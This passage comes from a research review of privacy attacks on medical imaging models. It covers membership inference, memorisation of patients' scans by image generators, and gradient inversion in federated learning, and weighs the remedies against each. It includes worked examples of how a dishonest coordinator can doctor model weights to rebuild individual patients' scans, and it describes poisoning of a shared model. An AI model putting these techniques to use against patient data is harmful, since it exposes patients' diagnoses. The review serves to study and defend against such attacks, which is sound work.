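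A more important limitation is that the team shrank nearly all its images to 64 by 64 pixels to save computing time. Hospital models usually work on more detailed images. The team did not establish how much the extra detail would change the result for each dataset, but its tests of larger models give some reason to expect more leakage.

### An attack on two public X-ray models

A real attacker can't train 200 copies of a hospital's model on the hospital's own patients, so Knolle and colleagues also attacked two already trained chest X-ray models under harder conditions. Both models came from TorchXRayVision, a free software library. The researchers used a newer version of the attack, which needs only one or two reference models because it compares the target scan with several hundred other scans. Their single reference model came from the same library and had already been trained on PadChest,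 a third X-ray collection, so the attack required no training and could run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor.

The team took 25,000 images each from CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each model, the images from its own dataset were the members and those from the other dataset were the non-members. The overall AUCs were 0.61 for the CheXpert model and 0.65 for the MIMIC-CXR model.

These figures are difficult to interpret because the members and non-members came from different hospitals. The attack may partly have picked up differences between the hospitals' images instead of traces of individual patients. Knolle and colleagues accept that the scores are not comparable with those from standard tests, but argue that a real attacker would also face scans from different hospitals. That is true of an attacker who wants to know whether a scan came from a certain hospital's collection,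 but it is less relevant to an insurer that already knows which hospital Mrs Keller went to and wants to know whether she was among the patients selected for training.

### Larger models and longer training

Leakage grew with model size. For the skin photographs, Knolle and colleagues counted the patients with an AUC of at least 0.95, treating each photograph as a separate patient because the dataset does not identify patients.

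| Model, from smallest to largest setting | Patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small residual network (WRN-28-2) | None |
| Larger residual network (WRN-40-4) | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, 64-pixel images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, 128-pixel images | 1 in 10 |

In a collection of 16,523 photographs, that is a rise from none to more than 1,600. The largest setting was also much better at diagnosis, so a developer would have good reason to choose it. But other things changed along with size. The last two rows use the same type of network on images of different sizes, and the transformer in the last row had already trained on more than 14 million everyday pictures. The team also kept the training settings it had chosen for the small network. On CheXpert, the trend was similar but leakage was lower, and the transformers leaked more than the smaller networks while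 being less accurate.

Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large network that someone else has trained on a vast set of images. They freeze this network, use it to turn each scan into a list of numbers, and train only a small "head" that turns those numbers into a diagnosis. Askari and Golnari tested whether such heads reveal that a patient was in their training data. They sampled 15,000 patients from each of two chest X-ray collections and trained 200 heads for each combination of collection, foundation model and type of head. A head was either a single linear layer, which computes weighted sums of the numbers, or a small neural network with one intermediate layer.

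| Collection and foundation model | Head | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Patients with an AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, RAD-DINO | Linear | 0.772 | 0.694 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| CheXpert, RAD-DINO | Small network | 0.766 | 0.907 | 12.4% | 59.6% |
| CheXpert, DINOv2 | Linear | 0.714 | 0.653 | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| CheXpert, DINOv2 | Small network | 0.715 | 0.827 | 5.3% | 28.3% |
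| NIH ChestX-ray14, RAD-DINO | Linear | 0.799 | 0.692 | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14, RAD-DINO | Small network | 0.804 | 0.810 | 7.2% | 16.8% |

With the radiology foundation model RAD-DINO on CheXpert, the small network leaked far more about who was in the training data than the linear layer did, and it was no better at diagnosis. Here even the attack's average result was far better than guessing.

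RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert images, so the images that a given head had not trained on were not new to the network underneath it. Askari and Golnari therefore treat the RAD-DINO results as an upper bound for a foundation model suited to the task. The gap between the two kinds of head probably doesn't depend on this overlap, because it also appeared with DINOv2, a general-purpose image model.

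The length of training mattered about as much as the type of head. When Askari and Golnari stopped training the small network on RAD-DINO after 5 passes through the CheXpert data instead of 30, the attack AUC fell from 0.907 to 0.694 and the diagnostic AUC stayed at 0.770. With another foundation model on the NIH collection, stopping early lowered the diagnostic AUC by about 0.02. Even so, developers have good reason to check the effect of stopping early before releasing a model.

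### Which patients are most exposed

Knolle and colleagues compared the most vulnerable 1% of records in each dataset with the dataset as a whole. In the emergency department data, records of Black patients were 31% more common in this group than overall, those of cancer patients 18%, and those of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, 126%.

The differences in the mammography data were much larger. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, and those of extremely dense breasts more than 8 times as often. The models had learned to predict breast density without any tumour labels. Suspicious mammograms are rare in a screening programme, and models apparently retain more about rare images whatever their task. Across the datasets, most over-represented groups supplied less than 20% of the records,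 although group size explained only part of the pattern.

Askari and Golnari found no support for the idea that a model exposes minority patients because it has learned to recognise their race, sex or age. All three of their foundation models encoded these traits, but patients whose traits were easier to read from the encodings were no more vulnerable than others. Removing most of the easily readable information about sex, race and age left the attack about as successful as before, with its AUC on RAD-DINO going from 0.907 to 0.913. The vulnerable patients tended to have an unusual number of findings, rare findings, or X-rays with few close neighbours in the data, but these features left most of the variation in vulnerability unexplained.

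The two studies are compatible, because a small group can contain many unusual records even if the model doesn't use group membership to pick them out. But the finding shows that removing demographic information from the features to improve fairness won't necessarily improve privacy.

### How often a positive result is wrong

The experiments usually test equal numbers of members and non-members. Outside the laboratory, most people were not in any given training set, and this changes how far anyone can trust a positive result. If a fraction π of the candidates are members, the share of positive results that are correct is

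precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR is the share of members that the attack flags and FPR is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake.

For the small network on RAD-DINO, the attack flagged 12.4% of members and 0.1% of non-members. At those rates, if an insurer tested 100,000 customers, of whom 1,000 were in the training set, the attack would correctly flag 124 members and wrongly flag 99 of the other 99,000 customers. Only 124 of the 223 positive results, or 56%, would be correct.

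| Members among the candidates | Correct positives, small network (12.4% found) | Correct positives, linear layer (2.9% found) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 93% | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 56% | 23% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 3% |

The row that applies depends on what the attacker already knows. A row near the bottom of the table applies to an insurer that screens all its customers, while one near the top applies to someone who knows that Mrs Keller visited the lung clinic at hospital C that year and that the hospital included many of the clinic's patients in the training data.

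The 12.4% is also generous to the attacker, because Askari and Golnari set the cut-off using the true membership of the people they tested, and drew the bell curves from 199 other heads trained on the same pool of patients. A real attacker would have to set the cut-off from reference models alone. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this restriction in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, using everyday photographs and other non-medical data. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on a well-trained CIFAR-10 model, but cut-offs taken from reference models produced an average rate of 0.033%, with large swings from model to model. With 1 member in 100 candidates, an average of 67% of the positive results were correct, compared with 100% when the cut-offs were tuned on the target itself.

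Better training weakened the attack further. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 10.3% of members in the original CIFAR-10 model. Stronger measures against overfitting cut this to 2.7%, and starting from a pretrained network cut it to 0.5%, while the model's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. Askari and Golnari also started from pretrained networks but found much more leakage, probably because the rest of the training differed. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues made only a few passes through the data and kept altering the images, whereas Askari and Golnari's leakiest heads were trained with 30 passes over fixed lists of numbers.

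Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also repeated the experiment 12 times, changing only the random starting point. At the strictest cut-off, any two runs agreed on about half of the images they flagged as members. Only 7.6% of the images flagged in at least one run were flagged in all 12. The general ranking from safest to most exposed was much more stable, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs. A hospital can therefore use such a test to learn roughly what kind of patient is at risk, but it can't delete the patients flagged in one run and assume the rest are safe.

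### The case that the threat is weak

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined 13 well-known attacks and concluded that they pose little threat in realistic conditions. Its main criticism is that researchers test attacks on models nobody would use. The review covers 61 pairings of an attack with a dataset. Of the 37 with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 used clearly overfitted models, whose accuracy was more than 10 percentage points higher on training data than on new data. Of the 50 pairings that reported accuracy on new data, 38 used models that fell well short of the best available. When 1 candidate in 10 was in the training data, at least 95% of the attack's positive results were correct in only 16 of the 61 pairings. No attack met all the review's conditions, which also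 included a reasonable amount of computation.

Much of this criticism is fair, and some of it applies to the medical studies. Both Knolle et al. and Askari and Golnari trained each model on half the available patients, whereas a hospital would normally use nearly all of them. The review argues that withholding so much data encourages overfitting.

The argument that these attacks need too much computation is less convincing. The review rates any attack that trains two or more extra models as expensive, but Knolle and colleagues estimate that all their experiments, which involved well over 1,000 models, would take about 900 hours (five to six weeks) on one data-centre graphics processor. Their attack on the public X-ray models required no training. Lack of expertise is also becoming less of an obstacle. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026)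 gave three AI agents a written specification that included a basic membership test, and two of them carried it out correctly on clinical prediction models in every run, without human help.

The review also sets a demanding standard, treating anything below 95% precision as leaving the patient with plausible deniability. This is sensible for a public accusation, but an insurer doesn't need proof to raise a premium. In the bottom row of the table, a positive result from the small network raises the probability that someone was in the training set from 0.1% to 11%. Jebreel and colleagues do acknowledge that uncertain results can provide leads for further investigation.

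### What membership tells someone who already has the scan

Another objection is that even a perfect attack may reveal little, because the attacker must already have the patient's record. Someone with a patient's X-ray, for example, could show it to a radiologist instead. For this reason, *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models (2025)*, which studies models trained on health records, distinguishes membership inference from direct exposure of patient data. It argues that detecting membership does not in itself show a privacy risk, especially if the training data had no names.

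Experiments have only partly tested how much an attacker still needs to know about the patient. Knolle and colleagues repeated their attack on emergency department records with most entries blanked out, leaving age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. They also tried it on electrocardiograms with only one of the 12 channels. The attack generally became weaker, but some patients still had high scores. The team did not run this test on images, so the results do not show whether an attacker could use a different X-ray of the same patient.

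Ben Glocker, one of Knolle's co-authors, replies in a statement reported by Ntumba for Imperial College London that membership can reveal a diagnosis when the training set is as narrow as Mrs Keller's. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. Someone who has a person's blood results might see nothing remarkable in them, but would learn of the cancer by finding that person in the training set.

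An attacker can also test whether a whole group of patients was in the training data. *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models (2026)* describes an attack on the clinical model LORIS that identifies which public patient datasets its developers used. Such a dataset may correspond to a small study, a rare type of cancer or a single institution, so the attack affects anyone known to have taken part.

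In their critical review, Jebreel and colleagues give a more theoretical reply, which they call the membership paradox. If a training set contains only some of a population, an attacker can't be certain that a matching record belongs to the target, because other people may share the same details. If it contains everyone, membership isn't secret. This argument works well for a table with a few columns, such as age, sex and postcode, but badly for chest X-rays, which are distinctive enough for software to recognise the same patient years later. A sarcoidosis training set also doesn't have to include every sarcoidosis patient for membership to reveal the disease. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing membership can violate privacy when the whole dataset comes from a sensitive setting, such as an addiction programme.

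The objection is therefore strong for a general chest X-ray model trained on everyone seen in an emergency department, but weak for Mrs Keller's model. Developers can tell which case applies before training.

### Which protections make a difference

Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning does not protect against this attack, because the attack uses only the trained model's outputs. Secure aggregation does not protect against it either, for the same reason.

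In their review, Jebreel and colleagues recommend ordinary measures against overfitting, which add little overhead and often improve the model. The results for short training and linear heads partly support this advice. But Knolle and colleagues had already taken such measures and still found highly exposed patients in every dataset. Even with the linear layer on RAD-DINO, 1.4% of CheXpert patients (about 150 of the 10,500 tested) had an AUC of 0.9 or more.

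Differential privacy guarantees an upper limit on the attack's AUC. Knolle and colleagues trained models with several privacy budgets on the electrocardiograms and the mammograms, and the patients' scores fell as the budget got smaller. But even at ε = 1, the strongest setting discussed, some patients scored above the limit because the team had applied the guarantee to each record separately. A woman with 18 mammograms in the training set has 18 records that can each reveal a little about her. To protect her fully, the developers would have to restrict the combined influence of all her images.

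## Experiments that find patients' scans in the output of image generators

Hospitals that cannot share their scans could train a generative model on them and share the artificial scans it produces. Outside researchers could then train their own models without seeing a real patient's image or joining a federation. But if the generator has memorised its training data, its output can include real patients' scans, exposing them to people who had no access to the originals.

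Generated scans can be useful for training diagnostic software. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) used generated CT slices to train software that detects blood clots in the lung. On real slices, it reached an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.872 for the same software trained on real data.

### How a diffusion model makes a scan and how it can repeat one

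Most recent generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. *Investigating Data Memorization in 3D Latent Diffusion Models for Medical Image Synthesis* (Dar, Ghanaat and colleagues, 2023) describes latent diffusion, the usual type for large scans.

1. An encoder compresses each training scan into a smaller array of numbers, from which a decoder can rebuild the scan.
2. The software mixes random noise into the compressed scan, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that almost nothing of the scan remains.
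3. A second network looks at the noisy version and learns to predict the noise.
4. To make a new scan, the software starts from pure noise, removes the predicted noise in many small steps, and decodes the result.

The mixing follows a simple formula:

zₜ = √a · z + √(1 − a) · ε

Here z is a number from the compressed scan, ε is the noise, and a sets how much of the scan remains. With a = 0.64, z = 0.80 and ε = −0.50, the noisy value is 0.8 × 0.80 − 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.34. A network that correctly predicts the noise, −0.50, can reverse this calculation and recover z, 0.80.

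A heavily noised image could have come from many different clean scans, but the network is trained to recover only the scans in its training set. If that set is small and each scan is used thousands of times, the network can learn to turn noise into those particular scans. Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, cite theoretical work showing that, for a large enough network, the ideal solution to the training task can be to reproduce the training set.

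### How researchers decide that a scan is a copy

A copied scan may come out flipped, slightly rotated or brighter than the original, so comparing pixels one by one would miss it. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, trained a network to turn each scan into a short list of numbers, with similar lists for altered versions of the same scan and different lists for different scans. They scored the similarity of two scans by the correlation between their lists.

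To choose a similarity threshold, the researchers found each training scan's closest match among real scans that the generator had not trained on. They set the threshold so that 5% of training scans had a match above it. They then counted a training scan as memorised if its similarity to any generated scan exceeded the threshold.

This method produces some false alarms by design. Even with a perfect generator, whose scans resembled those of new patients, it would flag some training scans as memorised, and it would flag more of them as the number of generated scans grew. Dar and colleagues tested the method on X-rays that the generator had never seen. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of them when they were compared with 5,000 generated images, 5.9% with 10,000 and 9.5% with 20,000. A reported share of memorised scans therefore means little without the threshold and the number of images generated.

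### What the 59% and 37% figures count

The often-quoted figure of 59% comes from the 2023 study. The team trained a generator on 242 small CT blocks, each cut out around a plaque in a heart artery, from a group of 65 patients. They generated 1,000 blocks and found the closest one to each training block. Two people compared each pair by eye and agreed that the generated block was a copy for 59% of the training blocks, or about 143. The team also trained a generator on 904 knee MRIs, made 3,600 new ones, checked 150 candidate pairs and found copies in 33% of them.

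The 2024 study covered four datasets and two widely used generators, and the team generated as many scans as each training set contained. The last column gives the result with augmentation, in which the training software randomly flipped and slightly rotated scans.

| Training data | Generator | Training scans memorised | Generated scans that were copies | Training scans memorised, with augmentation |
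|---|---|---|---|---|
| 242 heart CT blocks | MedDiff | 43.8% | 91.7% | 40.1% |
| 242 heart CT blocks | MONAI | 40.5% | 83.1% | 36.0% |
| 904 knee MRIs | MedDiff | 40.2% | 76.1% | 27.7% |
| 904 knee MRIs | MONAI | 48.2% | 87.4% | 27.1% |
| 1,000 brain MRIs | MedDiff | 24.8% | 37.3% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 brain MRIs | MONAI | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 chest X-rays | MONAI (2D) | 32.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% |

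The study's main figures, 37.2% of patient data memorised and 68.7% of synthetic scans identified as copies, are unweighted averages of the third and fourth columns, not shares of all the patients involved. The heart CT blocks came from only 51 patients but count twice in each average, while the 10,000 X-rays count once.

The heart CT results also show how much the method matters. The 2023 study found 59% with 1,000 generated blocks and human judges, and the 2024 study found 43.8% with the same type of generator, 242 generated blocks and an automatic threshold. Even so, false alarms cannot explain the main result, because with 10,000 generated X-rays the method flagged 32.6% of the training images and only 5.9% of the unseen ones.

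Two radiologists graded samples of the flagged copies. Of 25 heart CT copies, one radiologist rated 16 and the other rated 22 as exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast. Of 50 X-ray copies, one rated only 6 as exact and the other 13. They rated most of the others as copies with small differences, such as missing vessels or wires, and each rejected 6 as not being copies. Even an inexact copy may be enough to identify someone, because the software described earlier can match two X-rays of the same person taken years apart.

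Dar and colleagues conclude that latent diffusion models memorise more than other generators. Their results support this for X-rays, where a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of generator, produced no real copies and radiologists rated its images nearly as good. The results for 3D scans are less clear, because a transformer-based generator memorised more than either diffusion model, with 49.6% of the heart blocks, 58.3% of the knee scans and 40.2% of the brain scans memorised.

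### Better copy detectors

A detector trained to recognise general resemblance may overlook the small anatomical details that distinguish one brain from another. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) based their detector, DeepSSIM, on the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how closely two aligned images match in local structure. Computing the index for millions of pairs takes too long, so they trained a network to estimate it from embeddings, even when the images are not aligned. They classify two scans as duplicates if the score is at least 0.85, and as similar if it is between 0.6 and 0.85.

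To test DeepSSIM, three experts labelled 13,170 pairs of real and generated brain slices. Its F1 score, which combines the share of duplicates a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was on average 52% higher than the best existing method's. Its successor, DeepSSIM++, beat other detectors by 33 percentage points on aligned images and 46 points on shifted or distorted ones. These tests don't measure how often ordinary generators copy scans, because the team deliberately made its generator memorise them. It put up to 15 copies of each scan in the training set and gave each scan a text prompt containing the subject's ID.

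Generators can also produce a new view of a training patient that doesn't copy any one image. Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2025), in *LCMem*, built a detector for both copies and new views, and set its threshold to reject 5% of images of new people. Across five datasets, one of them photographs of faces, it found 69.6% of copies degraded by blur, noise or compression, but only 20.6% of degraded images that were different pictures of a known person. The best earlier methods found 56.9% and 6.3%, respectively.

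The same experiments suggest that a low re-identification score from a common privacy check is weak evidence that a synthetic dataset is safe. *CheXGenBench* (2025), a benchmark for synthetic chest X-rays, counts an image as re-identified if Packhäuser and colleagues' patient-matching network scores its match with any training image above a threshold. In Dombrowski and colleagues' tests, networks of this kind did well on random pairs, but they recognised at most 7% of the known people when they had to pick one patient out of a whole training set at the 5% threshold.

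### Testing the generator for membership

Someone who has the generator's weights can test whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data without finding a copy in the output. They add noise to the scan, have the model remove it, and measure how closely the result matches the original. Models usually restore training scans more accurately, but they also restore simple scans more accurately, so the test can mistake a simple scan for a training scan. Zhao, Tokuoka and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models*, reduce this problem by scoring only patches with a medium amount of detail. They leave out blank background, which any model restores easily, and the finest texture, which any model restores badly.

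At a false-positive rate of 1%, their test identified 40.9% of the training images for a chest X-ray generator, compared with 17.6% for the best earlier method. For a brain MRI generator, it identified 32.8%. The brain result is less reliable because all the images not used in training came from one hospital that supplied no training data, the same problem as in the attack on the public X-ray models. In the X-ray experiment, both groups of images came from the same collection, but the generator had only about 3,600 training images and, at the stated number of training steps, was trained on each one more than 5,000 times.

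### What increases copying and what the remedies cost

Larger training sets reduce the share of scans copied but not always the number. When Dar and colleagues increased the training set from 5,000 X-rays to 20,000 and kept the number of passes through the data constant, the memorised share fell from about 54% to 18%, but the number of memorised X-rays rose from 2,700 to 3,500. When they instead fixed the number of training steps, so that the larger set got fewer passes, the share for 20,000 X-rays was only 5.7%. More data therefore protects patients mainly when developers don't train for longer to match. Duplicate images increase memorisation because the network trains on the same image more often. Removing them before training should take little effort.

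Stopping training early may also limit memorisation with little loss of image quality. Memorisation kept rising throughout training, but the quality of generated X-rays stopped improving after about 33,000 steps of a run that normally lasts 200,000. Dar and colleagues measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of real and generated images; lower is better. In the heart and brain data, FID fluctuated without a clear pattern, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop.

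Augmentation cut memorisation of X-rays to 5.6%, roughly the false-alarm rate, and of brain scans to between 6% and 9%. It helped much less with the heart data. With augmentation, however, the X-ray generator tended to blur or omit small features such as wires, and the brain generator produced unrealistic images. Smaller networks also memorised less, except on the heart data.

Text prompts can make copying worse. Dutt (2025), in *The Devil is in the Prompts*, studied generators trained on the chest X-rays and reports of MIMIC-CXR. The most memorised prompts contained the markers that had replaced names and other identifiers in the reports to protect privacy. The generators tied these markers to particular images, and existing remedies applied during image generation did not solve the problem.

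Developers can also train the generator with differential privacy. Daum, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *On Differentially Private 3D Medical Image Synthesis with Controllable Latent Diffusion Models*, measured how much this reduced the quality of synthetic heart MRI, using 42,192 UK Biobank exams for training. They specified the heart's size and the phase of the heartbeat, and checked whether the generated scans matched.

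| Training | ε | FID | Correlation of requested and actual left-ventricle volume | Correct phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | None | 15.36 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Private, after training on public scans | 10 | 26.77 | 0.21 | 53% |
| Private, after training on public scans | 1 | 29.68 | 0.14 | 53% |
| Private, after training on public scans | 0.1 | 42.67 | 0.17 | 52% |
| Private, from scratch | 10 | 92.52 | 0.05 | 50% |

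Starting with public scans of just 150 patients produced recognisable hearts instead of unusable images. But the private generators got the phase right about as often as random guessing would, so a researcher could not rely on the labels. Stronger guidance towards the request raised the volume correlation to 0.53 at ε = 10 but made the images worse (an FID of 39.38).

Privacy protection can reduce performance much less for simpler pictures. *From Easy to Hard++* (2026) reports that differential privacy at ε = 10 lowered the accuracy of classifiers trained on the generated images by 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points on four general benchmark sets. Another option is to protect only part of the process. *FedDP-PALD* (2026) adds noise to a statistical summary of the hospitals' data that guides a shared generator. This cut an attack's AUC from 0.62 to about 0.5, the level of random guessing, but the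 privacy guarantee doesn't cover the federated training that comes before the summary.

### When synthetic scans protect patients

The most reassuring result comes from He, Zhao and colleagues (2026). In *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions*, they trained a non-diffusion generator on a very large set of 438,905 CT and MRI slices. A copy detector did no better than chance on its output, and a membership test that used the model itself identified 3.5% of the training-set members at a 1% false-positive rate. They ran the membership test on the smallest of their four models, so the larger ones, which make better images, could leak more.

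Thalhammer and colleagues generate new slices by sampling near the compressed codes of real slices and discarding samples that fall too close to any of them. They found no direct copies among 38,000 generated slices, but they describe the method as "privacy-aware" and say it offers no formal guarantee. A search for direct copies could also miss new views of the same patient, which even LCMem usually fails to detect when the image is degraded.

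Collections like the one containing Mrs Keller's X-ray are harder to protect. Suppose hospital C trains a generator on its thousand sarcoidosis X-rays and publishes the output as artificial images. If one of them is a close copy of hers, a thief who has the old X-ray from her clinic, labelled with her name, could match the two and learn her diagnosis, just as if the hospital had published the original. An attacker may not need an earlier scan of the patient. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (Dombrowski and Kainz, 2026) gives the example of someone who knows that a patient once swallowed a ring and searches the synthetic scans for it.

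They tested this idea by planting a distinctive mark in a training image and generating 50,000 images from each model. With 546 breast images in the training set, the whole marked image reappeared 57 times. With 4,708 chest X-rays it reappeared twice, and with around 12,000 or more images of other kinds it never did. Copying largely stopped at about 5,000 images, but larger training sets are not necessarily safe. The images in these tests were only 28 pixels wide, and Dar and colleagues found thousands of copies from a training set of 20,000 X-rays. Finding no copies in a sample also does not prove that a generator cannot make them, especially if the hospital releases the generator and outsiders can write their own prompts. Dombrowski and Kainz found that unusual prompts could retrieve training images.

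The generators in their experiments never learned to put the rare mark on a new, artificial patient. They either reproduced the whole original image or left the mark out. If real rare features behave the same way, synthetic scans can replace real ones for common findings in a large and varied collection, but they are a poor substitute for sharing rare cases. The published set would either lack the unusual features researchers wanted or contain recognisable scans of the patients who had them.

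## Experiments that rebuild scans from the updates hospitals send

Gradient inversion is an attack that tries to reconstruct a hospital's scans from the update it sends in federated learning. The attacker needs access to the training process, so the most likely attacker is the coordinator or someone who has broken into its server. Researchers have recovered images almost perfectly under some conditions and only blurred outlines under others, and they disagree about which conditions resemble a real hospital federation.

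### How one neuron gives away its input

A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, sums the results and adds one more adjustable number, the bias. Take a neuron whose input is a scan of just two pixels, with values 3 and 5. During training, the software calculates an error signal, which says how much the loss would change if the neuron's output rose slightly. Suppose it is 0.2. The gradient for each weight is the error signal times the matching pixel, and the gradient for the bias is the error signal itself:

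weight gradient = 0.2 × (3, 5) = (0.6, 1.0)

bias gradient = 0.2

Dividing the first by the second gives (3, 5), which is the scan.

A coordinator that receives updated weights instead of a gradient can subtract the weights it sent out and divide by the learning rate. This gives the exact gradient if the hospital took one training step, and an estimate if it took several.

Averaging over patients makes the division less informative. Suppose a second patient has pixels (1, 9) and an error signal of 0.6.

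| | Pixels | Error signal | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | (3, 5) | 0.2 | (0.6, 1.0) | 0.2 |
| Patient 2 | (1, 9) | 0.6 | (0.6, 5.4) | 0.6 |
| Average | | | (0.6, 3.2) | 0.4 |

The division now gives (1.5, 8), which is neither patient's scan. It is a blend of one quarter of patient 1 and three quarters of patient 2, in proportion to their error signals. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, give the general formula for a batch of any size:

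weight gradient / bias gradient = Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ, where αⱼ = δⱼ / Σₖ δₖ

Here xⱼ is patient j's scan and δⱼ is that patient's error signal. Many networks use neurons that output zero when their sum is negative, and a patient whose scan leaves such a neuron at zero adds nothing to the blend. If only one patient's scan in the batch activates the neuron, the division returns that scan exactly, however large the batch is.

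### Adjusting a trial image until its gradient matches

The older family of attacks suits an "honest-but-curious" coordinator, which follows the protocol but studies what it receives.

1. The attacker starts with a trial image, such as random noise or an average chest X-ray.
2. It runs the image through the shared model and computes the gradient that the image would have produced.
3. It measures how far this gradient is from the hospital's.
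4. It changes the pixels slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats the process thousands of times.

In symbols, the attacker looks for the image x′ that minimises

‖∇ℓ(w; x′) − g‖² + R(x′)

where g is the hospital's gradient and R is a penalty for unrealistic images. The penalty matters because very different images can produce nearly the same gradient. It may simply discourage speckle, or the attacker may search only among images that a generative model can produce.

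An attacker can also use statistics from batch normalisation layers, which many networks contain. These layers rescale the numbers inside the network using their average and spread, which hospitals may send with the gradient. The attacker can then require the trial image to produce the same average and spread. Jiang, Ma and Yang (2025), in *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning*, explain that this works especially well on medical images, because the scans in one dataset look alike and their statistics are stable.

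### Altering the model to separate the patients

A dishonest coordinator can choose weights that keep patients' data from blending. Suppose it gives two neurons the same weights, so that both add up the two pixels, but different biases, so that neuron A responds only to totals above 9 and B to totals above 7. Patient 1's total is 8 and patient 2's is 10, so A responds only to patient 2 and B to both. The coordinator also sets the later layers so that each patient produces the same error signal at both neurons.

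| | Average weight gradient | Average bias gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron B (both patients) | (0.6, 3.2) | 0.4 |
| Neuron A (patient 2 only) | (0.3, 2.7) | 0.3 |
| B minus A | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.1 |

Dividing the last row gives (3, 5), which is patient 1's exact scan. With a thousand neurons and closely spaced thresholds, a coordinator can separate the scans in a large batch the same way.

The two families therefore depend on different assumptions.

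| Assumption | Adjusting a trial image | Altering the model |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Follows the protocol | Sends doctored weights, and in some attacks a changed network design |
| Batch size | Usually below 64 images, and best with one | Up to about 2,000 records in tests |
| Local training | More steps between updates weaken the attack | Exact after one step; after several, the attacker must estimate the gradient |
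| Normalisation statistics | Some of the strongest versions use them | Not needed |

### Tests on chest X-rays and brain MRI

In 2023, Hatamizadeh and colleagues examined whether these attacks make federated learning unsafe for medical images. According to Jiang and colleagues, Hatamizadeh's team found that normalisation statistics and a template image made the attack much stronger, and that leakage grew during training because the statistics became more accurate.

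Jiang and colleagues ran the same attack with the same division of data among nine clients. One client had only one image, and the others trained in batches of four or eight. The reconstructed chest X-rays had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.53 to the closest real image, where 1 means identical, and 0.80 in the region that mattered most to the model's diagnosis. Photographs of the back of the eye scored 0.41 overall and 0.57 in that region.

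*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* (Raggio, Bucher and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result for brain scans. The researchers attacked a federation that trains a model to turn MRI into artificial CT, which radiotherapy planners can use to calculate doses without giving the patient a separate CT scan. The study included 102 patients at five centres, four of which trained the model.

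The team used Deep Leakage from Gradients, a 2019 attack, to try to rebuild single MRI slices from the gradient. After 30,000 rounds of adjustment, the images showed the rough shape of the head but no identifiable detail. The average SSIM was 0.16, and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was 11 decibels, which means that the typical pixel error was more than a quarter of the full brightness range. At a PSNR of 20, the error would be a tenth of that range, and at 40, a hundredth.

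Raggio and colleagues suggest that the network's normalisation layers and the mixing of patients in each batch protected the scans. Mixing cannot explain this result, because they attacked gradients from one slice at a time. They call the test an upper bound on the risk because a batch of one favours the attacker. It does, but their attack was basic and used neither normalisation statistics nor a generative model. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the same federation would resist Hatamizadeh and colleagues' attack.

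The same study shows that an update can leak information even when no image can be rebuilt from it. In a membership test, the coordinator computed the gradient that a given MRI–CT pair would produce and measured how closely its direction matched that of each centre's update. The AUC was 0.92 to 0.99 across the four centres. The coordinator already had the original scans, and the centres used different scanners, so some of this success may have come from recognising a centre's images rather than a particular patient's. Hiding individual updates in a sum reduced the AUC to 0.23 to 0.56. Raggio and colleagues describe this range as near random, but 0.23 is not, because an attacker who reversed every answer would score 0.77.

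The team also tested poisoning, in which a dishonest hospital spoils the shared model. When they replaced the largest centre's training images with noise, the average error at the other centres rose from 87–119 Hounsfield units to 740–790. (On this CT density scale, water is 0 and air is −1,000.) Taking the median of the centres' weights instead of the average brought the error back to 85–131. With only 10% noise, the median helped less consistently, perhaps because such a small change looks like an ordinary difference between scanners. Using the median also conflicts with secure aggregation, because the coordinator has to see every centre's update.

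### What a similarity score says about identity

SSIM measures how closely two images match in local structure, not whether anyone could recognise the patient. Chest X-rays show two lungs, a heart and ribs, so a reconstruction can score fairly well by looking like a typical chest.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues' leakage measure addresses this by comparing the reconstruction with the average of the dataset as well:

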